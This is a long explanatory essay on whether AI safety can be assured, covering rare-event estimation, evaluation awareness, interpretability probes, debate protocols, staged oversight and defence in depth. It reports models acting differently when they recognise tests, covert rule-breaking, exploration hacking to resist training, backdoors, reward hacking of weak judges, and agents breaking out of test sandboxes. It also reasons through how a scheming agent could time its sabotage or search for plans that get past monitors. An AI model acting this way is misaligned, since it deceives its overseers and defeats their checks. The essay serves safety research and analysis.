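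Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's internal state. Their main version splits the state recorded in each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the tester counts how many would produce the rare output. This approach assumes the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was generally more accurate than this extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

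In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found serious weaknesses in both importance sampling and the recombination method. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate the risk, because parts that are uncorrelated can still depend on each other. Their own method splits the rare event into stages that are each common enough to sample. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given that the earlier stages happened. This method was often more accurate than recombination, but it can also be biased because it relies on an approximate description of the model's internal states. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone worried about catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates.

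This research is still very far from a guarantee for a large model. The target is a single word or fragment, and the inputs come from simple random patterns that researchers can write down exactly, whereas nobody can describe what users will ask next year that way. It is also hard to know when to trust an estimate. Wu and Hilton could check theirs only because it is feasible to run a tiny model four billion times. For a large model and a rarer event, researchers would have no true answer to compare with. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to statistical models of software, which may be accurate for moderate failure rates and wrong for very low ones.

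### When use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose one invoice in ten million has an unusual layout that always makes the agent pay the wrong account. The agent has about a 74 per cent chance of passing three million random tests. If it passes, the resulting claim that it fails less than once in a million invoices is true. Then a popular accounting program adopts that layout, which now appears on one invoice in 1,000. The agent hasn't changed, but it fails 10,000 times as often.

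A tester can allow for a limited amount of distribution shift. If no input is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of *k*. For *k* = 1,000, a system that fails once in a billion tests would fail at most once in a million uses. This is one reason to estimate failure probabilities that seem too small to matter.

But someone has to know *k*, and an attacker can make it very large. A fraudster who discovers the layout will use it on every invoice. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another.

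Developers can reduce this problem by testing on recent usage records and repeating the tests as customers' habits change. They can't do this for the first critical try, because no usage record includes a real opportunity to overpower humanity.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently in tests than in use if it can tell them apart. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. They measured it from the model's written reasoning, where models sometimes remark that a situation looks like a test.

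A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise, so the increase doesn't show that a fifth of its good behaviour was pretence. But Apollo and OpenAI also altered the models' reasoning to see how recognising a test affected behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. The same study's main result was that special training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent, and some of that improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

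The problem soon affected tests of new products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes a preliminary examination by Apollo. Apollo saw no glaring misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It confirmed no case of sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could tell test scenarios from real ones when the testers asked. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed it.

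The effect on the statistics is severe. Suppose a model would do something forbidden with probability *f* when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, each test reveals the behaviour with probability (1 − *a*) × *f*. After *n* clean tests, the rule of three gives

*f* ≤ 3/(*n* × (1 − *a*))

If the model recognises none of the tests (*a* = 0), three million clean results let the tester put *f* below one in a million. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, the limit rises to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. An honest model and a perfect pretender would both pass every test, so even a billion clean results would not change the odds that the model is honest.

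The formula also shows why a few hundred very realistic tests can reveal more than millions of artificial ones. If the model mistakes only 1 per cent of tests for real use and misbehaves in all of those, 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But the tester doesn't know *a*, and the tests may all share a detail that gives them away. If the model correctly guessed that this detail indicated a test, none of the tests would catch it.

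### Dangerous or uninformative

In *Science* in April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that better tests can't establish the safety of long-term planning agents, which developers train by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. The best plan for a sufficiently capable agent of this kind may be to take control of its reward and stop people from interfering.

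Testers could find out whether the agent would do this by giving it a real opportunity to escape human control, but the test might cause the catastrophe. They could give it a fake opportunity instead, but a capable agent may recognize that it is fake and behave well. On this argument, a test is either unsafe or uninformative. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

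The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, shows that the first danger is not only theoretical.

Defenders of testing reply that an agent may find it hard to tell whether an opportunity to misbehave is real, especially if testers copy real situations. OpenAI has built tests from records of real conversations, which models are less likely to recognise as tests. An agent that can't tell the difference must either risk exposure or let real opportunities pass as well. This is a strong reply for ordinary misconduct, such as lying to a customer, because the records contain thousands of chances to lie. It is weaker for a takeover, because a patient agent could wait for evidence that testers can't easily forge, such as months of world events confirmed by many independent sources.

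Testers can also measure what an agent can do instead of what it intends to do. If it can't break out of a sealed computer even when trained to try as hard as possible, its intentions matter less. An agent might deliberately do badly on such a test, though training it on the task makes that harder. These tests can justify using today's weaker systems. This doesn't contradict Cohen and his co-authors, whose argument begins with an agent capable enough to escape. A test of ability can't show that such an agent is safe, so any case for its safety has to rest on its intentions.

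The argument applies less to a model that answers single questions and pursues no long-term reward, because such a model has less reason to deceive its testers. But companies increasingly train models to complete long tasks, so this exception may cover fewer of the systems that matter.

### Reading the model's internal workings

If a model can fake its behaviour, researchers may learn more from its internal workings. Interpretability research tries to work out what the calculations inside a neural network represent.

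In 2024 Anthropic researchers built a simple detector, called a probe, for models they had deliberately trained to misbehave after a particular trigger, such as a prompt that gave the year as 2024. They built the probe from the models' internal activity while the models answered questions such as whether they were doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished good behaviour from bad almost perfectly. The researchers warned that a model which became deceptive during ordinary training might not show such a clear signal.

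In March 2025 Anthropic described a blind test of several methods. One group trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, and four other teams looked for that objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the team that could only converse with the model did not. This is good evidence that internal access helps, but the successful teams also used the training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

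Interpretability can also make ordinary tests more informative. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic identified internal patterns linked to recognising tests and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This method lets testers observe the model when it is less likely to recognise a test, but nobody can confirm that it has stopped recognising tests entirely, and suppressing the patterns may change the model in other ways.

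Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability methods will not reliably find deceptive AI. He still considers them useful, but thinks that failing to find deception in a model can't establish that there is none. Gross and colleagues met a similar limit in their work on compact proofs, where they could not fully explain even a one-layer model.

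The size of the gap depends on how often the method misses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is deceptive, and uses a detector that catches 99 per cent of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. If the detector finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to about one in 900, which is a large improvement for one examination. For that chance to fall to one in 100 million, the detector could miss only about one deceptive model in 11 million. By the rule of three, confirming that miss rate would require testing the detector on about 33 million deceptive models and catching them all, whereas Anthropic's blind test used one.

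## Can AI systems supervise other AI systems with a guarantee?

Developers can use tests and probes to look for misalignment in a trained model, or they can try to prevent it by judging the model's work correctly during training. But training teaches a model to produce whatever its judge approves, including work the judge approves by mistake. If an engineer can't tell a sound bridge design from one that only looks sound, training will reward both equally. People will often be in this engineer's position once models do work that no human expert could do.

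Scalable oversight methods help people judge work they could not judge alone, usually by using other AI systems. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person or a weaker model then decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward.

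In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice argues for a holiday in Alaska and Bob argues for Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare every destination in the world. This works if, as they put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

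### Counting primes with a weak judge

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all 16. Alice must therefore split her claim into two halves, and Bob picks the half he thinks is false.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
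|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false half to challenge. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the first million numbers takes about 20 rounds and still ends with one simple check.

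Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check proposed solutions to problems in the class NP, which includes the hardest scheduling puzzles. When both debaters play optimally, the judge can use their debate to decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

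Optimal play means both debaters always find the best possible move, which can take an astronomical amount of computation. Bob could challenge the right half only because he knew how many primes each half contained. The theorem also assumes the judge never makes a mistake at the last step. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and say experiments are needed to determine whether debate works with real people and models.

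### A lie that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. Suppose *x* is a 600-digit product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can quickly determine that *x* is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob has to guess which. She then divides the range he picks in the same way, and after three rounds the chance that his range contains the factor is one in 1,000. Bob will almost certainly lose, even though he knows that Alice is lying.

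Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had come up in experiments without anyone planning them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the lie. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick a probability he got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong it is.

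In the example, Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can't find the false one either. She will probably pick a true one, for which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick in the next round, he will be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little by lying.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can break the question into claims that she can answer and her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the following holds for every ε:

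if each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong together, one of the steps is certain to be wrong.

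Under the new rules, an honest Alice with a long, delicate proof loses just as a liar would, because the protocol can't distinguish them and rejects both. This is safe, but it makes debate less useful for the sort of reasoning that mathematicians and programmers do. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels into which she breaks the question, but this minimum can be tiny. With five levels, it is one in 4,096 if ρ is 4 and one in a trillion if ρ is 100, which is too small for any real training run to detect. Bob may also need far more computing power than "comparable" suggests, because the bound on his work contains the term 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each step. This term is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

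The first version of the proof, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. For about a year, the theorem had the kind of hidden flaw that Ord and colleagues warned about.

### An agent that may make mistakes, but not big ones

One plan that relied on it was the debate-based argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched at the UK AI Security Institute in May 2025, when the new protocol was still unpublished. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours, in which it does a week or two of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research with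 false results. The argument that it won't has four premises:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first two premises involve the asymptotic guarantee. A theorem about debate shows that answers are mostly correct at equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. It doesn't establish how close a real training run gets to equilibrium in a given number of weeks. Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can quickly find the equilibrium of a game small enough to write down in a table, but they acknowledge that this is weak evidence about neural networks.

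The first premise also needs the model to explore honestly, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If Bob knows an argument that would expose a certain kind of sabotage but never uses it, training can't strengthen it. His scores will stop improving, and the developers may think he has learned all he can. This behaviour is called exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to hold back in this way, and the models then resisted further training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. Leading models can also reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they know enough about their training. Because the researchers created the resistance on purpose, their experiment shows that it is possible but not how common it is.

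Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If his extra training barely lowers her reward, she was probably already playing about as well as she could.

For the second premise, they compare debate with an imaginary process in which people judge every possible line of argument. Debate is supposed to reach the same verdict by following only one line. But the imaginary process gives the truth only if people's mistakes are random, because training averages out random mistakes but teaches the AI to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. Some true claims, such as a hunch that an experiment is worth running, may also be hard to defend by argument.

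The last two premises explain why the argument can tolerate occasional errors. Debates continue while the agent works, and the developers regularly retrain it on the results, so an error that debate catches becomes less likely next time. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions in each run, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of sabotage in a run is about one in 14 million if sabotage takes five harmful actions, but about 10 per cent if it takes only one. Retraining also cannot help after an action that kills everyone or cannot be reversed.

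A scheming agent wouldn't make its errors independently. Over 50 runs totalling 5,000 actions, it could behave perfectly in the first 49 and take all five harmful actions in the last, which would exactly match the permitted rate of one in 1,000. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works only if separate runs can't coordinate. Resetting the data centre helps, but copies of the same model might make the same choice without communicating.

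They say that nobody can make a strong case from this sketch with current techniques, and that its assumption of low stakes probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope a carefully confined early system could do alignment research that makes later ones safer.

### How well people and models judge debates

The first experiment was encouraging but very simple. Irving and colleagues gave a classifier only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When two competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent.

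Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and about half of them began with a false belief about it. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When they heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for either side, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The gains from debate and voting are real, but they left accuracy only about 8 and 15 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

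Debate mostly didn't make weaker AI models better judges. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. This matters because people don't have time to judge the millions of debates in a training run, so developers would have to have a model judge most of them.

The mistakes are also systematic. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2), even though the evidence in the story stayed the same. The study included only debates in which the trick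 had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debate might show a smaller effect. However, training a model to win debates would also reinforce whatever swayed the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge, using the right answers only to measure progress. Without a debate, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 per cent. In the debate version, a second player, using the same model, criticised each solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level as training continued. Training on the right answers themselves gave 77.3 per cent.

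This is the best evidence so far that debate improves training. But at first the critic learned to win nearly every debate by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting the critic to 150 words, and they think critics will fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The fix depended on someone noticing the problem, and in mathematics they could check the solutions against known answers.

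In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped weak judges in three of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement beat debate by 6.3 per cent for the weakest judges, but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.

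*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

### When the supervisor is weaker

None of these experiments measured how quickly supervision gets worse as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They had many language models play both roles and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which the Guard's chance of winning is

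*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *G* and *H* are the two players' ratings in that game. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then worked out how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. From this they estimated how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 points above the supervisor in general ability, if the supervisor worked in the best number of stages.

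| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

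The details are somewhat more hopeful. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code the reverse was true, but the stronger Houdinis did better only because their backdoors were more likely to work. The backdoors were no harder to spot. A developer may therefore be able to choose forms of supervision in which extra intelligence helps the supervisor more than its opponent.

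These numbers are weak forecasts. The models were acting out assigned roles, and the games are far simpler than real research. Engels and colleagues also didn't run the stages one after another, but calculated the results from curves fitted to single games. Their study is still the most direct attempt to measure supervision as an aviation regulator would, and its figures are far from what such a regulator would accept.

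### Each generation checks the next

In staged supervision, people check a model slightly more capable than the ones they trust, then use it to check the next one, and so on, so no supervisor is much less capable than the model it checks. If every stage has to succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so each added stage that might fail lowers it.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first supervisor, and at equal general ability a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini. The formula from Engels and colleagues then gives:

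| Number of stages | Guard's chance at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 88% | 13% |

Smaller steps help at first because each check is easier. Eventually, the extra checks add more risk than the easier checks remove, because the Guard loses one game in 11 even against an equal. The Guard would need an advantage of about 3,600 points at every stage to get through ten stages with a total risk of one in 100 million, Russell's more lenient limit.

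Whether errors accumulate in this way depends on what a misaligned generation does to the next. Suppose each aligned generation has a 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned successor. If a misaligned model always approves successors like itself, as Hubinger fears, the chance that the tenth generation is aligned is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Suppose instead that people have a 50 per cent chance of catching a misaligned generation before it shapes the next, and that they replace it with an aligned one when they do. The chance that the tenth generation is aligned is then about 91 per cent, and it stays there however long the chain becomes. But the chance that all ten are aligned is still only about 60 per cent. Correction therefore works only if no misaligned generation does anything irreversible before people catch it.

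Carlsmith's case for working in stages relies on a period in which this condition holds. In a later essay in his series, he describes a feedback loop in which safe access to one generation of AI helps people improve their safety methods, measure risks and hold back dangerous development, which then helps them use the next generation safely. He sees a "sweet spot" in which systems are capable enough to help a great deal but can't yet overpower people who take precautions. He accepts that people might misjudge the AI's safety work, the AI might sabotage it, and there might be too little time. His argument gives a reason to expect better odds from working in stages than from one large jump, but it doesn't put a limit on the risk.

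Sceptics doubt that people will be able to judge even the small steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that breaking up a hard question can leave parts that are still hard. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether the next generation is scheming, and if they misjudge this, every safety argument that cites the experiment fails. The paper accepts that breaking up a question is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but leaves open how often they are.

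Small faults can also grow from one generation to the next without any scheming. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to imitate their own predecessors. The models became progressively more misaligned on tests with harmful requests, even when the training prompts were harmless. Each model taught the next but did not check it, so the experiment doesn't show that supervision in stages would fail. It does give developers a reason to compare each new model with the first one they trusted as well as with its predecessor, which may have drifted in the same direction.

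## Can several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one?

Besides supervising a model, a developer can test it, examine its internal workings, put a verified guard in front of its tools and monitor it in use. Engineers call this defence in depth. Several safeguards protect against the same accident, so it happens only if all of them fail. The psychologist James Reason compared such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

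Suppose the company with the invoice agent has three safeguards against forged invoices. The agent refuses suspicious invoices, a second AI model reviews each payment, and a clerk checks what remains. Each safeguard on its own would miss one forgery in 100. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same forgery with probability 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

Now suppose all three compare the invoice with the same supplier record, and in one case in 1,000 the forger has managed to alter that record. This accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's misses, and in these cases all three fail together. If *p* is each safeguard's miss rate and β is the share of its misses that come from the common cause, the chance that *n* safeguards all miss is about

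β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

| Number of safeguards | Risk if all misses are independent | Risk if a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A fourth safeguard divides the risk by 100 if the misses are independent, but with the shared record it removes less than 0.1 per cent of the risk. To reach Russell's more lenient limit of one in 100 million, the company would have to ensure that at most about one miss in a million came from a common cause, however many safeguards it added. To confirm this, by the rule of three, it would need about 300 million forgeries without a joint miss.

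### Drawing the ways to fail

Engineers look for such shared causes with a fault tree. They put the accident at the top and work backwards through the failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures that are each enough on their own. For the invoice company, the accident is that a forger gets paid. An OR gate below it joins two branches, an altered supplier record and an AND gate that joins three separate misses.

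The analyst then lists the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident, called minimal cut sets. The altered record is a cut set with only one member, which the FAA forbids for catastrophic failures in aircraft. If the analyst had left the record out, the tree would have shown only the three separate misses and a risk of about one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000 even though the arithmetic is right.

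Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile's launch system, and the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made them a standard tool in nuclear power. Nuclear engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once. Fukushima Daiichi had several emergency generators, but in 2011 one tsunami flooded most of them or the equipment that distributed their power.

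The share β in the formula is what nuclear analysts call the beta factor. For identical components, they often start with a value of about 0.1, as in the table, and adjust it using failure records from many plants. AI developers have no comparable records, so they must reason about which of their safeguards would fail together.

### Seven techniques and what defeats them

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) attempts this for alignment techniques. The paper points out that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If the failures always coincided, all ten would fail one time in ten, and a single technique that failed one time in 100 would be safer than the ten combined.

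They consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- **Cost:** safety may cost more than developers are willing or able to pay, usually in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems may work together against the people who use one to check another.
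- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Judging:** it may be hardly easier to judge work than to do it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training rewards what they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
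| AI feedback | Another AI rates the outputs according to written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to outperform it | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
| Debate | Two models argue and a judge picks the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation; cost is unclear |
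| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the combined work | Cost, generalisation |

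The cheapest techniques fail under the same conditions. Adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong training to human feedback doesn't protect against any of the five conditions that make human feedback fail. Dung and Mai attribute this to the standard way of building models, which all three techniques rely on.

The failure modes of debate and representation engineering overlap much less, because only poor generalisation defeats both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on adding debate to standard training, with representation engineering as a further layer. They also recommend research on generalisation, because poor generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Companies are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification while they fear falling behind, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects develop them.

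By this measure, Scientist AI and representation engineering share no weakness and look like an even better pair. But cost differs from the other conditions, because a company that finds Scientist AI too expensive won't build it, leaving only representation engineering.

Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. The invoice company's three safeguards, for example, leave a risk of one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the altered record. Adding a fourth safeguard that misses only one forgery in 100 but uses the same record leaves the risk unchanged. Adding a phone call to the supplier, which misses one forgery in five but doesn't depend on the record, reduces the risk to one in 5,000.

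The comparison is a useful start, but nobody can calculate a risk from it. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and they judge only whether a condition gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, not how large that chance is. Some of their judgements also conflict. In their summary table, for example, neither deception nor collusion gives iterated amplification a non-negligible chance of failing, but their text says that it may be prone to both. They also judge that debate is not at risk from deception, based on theorems about honest debaters, but nobody knows how close real training comes to the play those theorems assume.

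The techniques may not be compatible with each other. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering all fit today's training methods. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but today's models acquire most of their abilities before they are aligned.

### A failure that looks for the gaps

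A misaligned AI that opposes its safeguards may look for a plan that gets past all of them, whereas a tsunami doesn't adapt to the sea wall. The AI itself would then be a common cause of the safeguards' failure.

Suppose three independent safeguards each miss one harmful plan in 100, so that one plan in a million gets past all three. A system that picks a harmful plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A system that could predict which plans each safeguard would miss, and considered a million plans before acting, would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. The safeguards are still independent, but the search has removed most of the protection they provide. If the system can't make these predictions, and people stop it after one failed attempt, considering more plans hardly helps it.

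A model's capability can also make safeguards fail together, even without any search. Suppose a new model has a 90 per cent chance of being ordinary, in which case each of three safeguards misses one harmful action in 100. It has a 10 per cent chance of being so capable that each misses half. Within each case, the safeguards miss independently. On average, each safeguard misses 5.9 per cent of harmful actions. Multiplying the three averages gives a joint miss about once in 4,900 harmful actions, but the true figure is one in 80 because all three safeguards get worse in the same case.

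Ten tests might count as ten safeguards against an ordinary model, but as only one against a model that recognises when it is being tested. Defence in depth is therefore much better evidence of safety against accidents, and against AI systems too weak to predict their safeguards, than against a superintelligence.

Having a separate team build each safeguard helps less than one might expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, multiple programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult points.

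Safeguards that depend on different facts seem more promising. The invoice guard compares account numbers, regardless of how persuasive a message is. A limit of $5,000 per payment caps the loss whatever the agent intends. For each safeguard, a developer can write down which assumptions would have to be false for it to fail. If three safeguards share an assumption, the developer should count them as one when that assumption is in doubt.

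A single administrative error can also disable several safeguards at once. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an internal setting meant only for Anthropic employees was active on platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. It turned off the filters meant to stop the models from helping to make biological weapons, as well as the logs that could have revealed the problem. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected 133 million conversations with about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later searched all the conversations and found no clearly malicious use, but concluded that other unknown problems had become more likely.

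A second shared cause led to the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but in all four cases the same configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The tests depended on isolation because the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

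### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

Not all safeguards have a failure rate, so judging them together requires a developer to combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a debate-based argument was an early attempt at one for AI.

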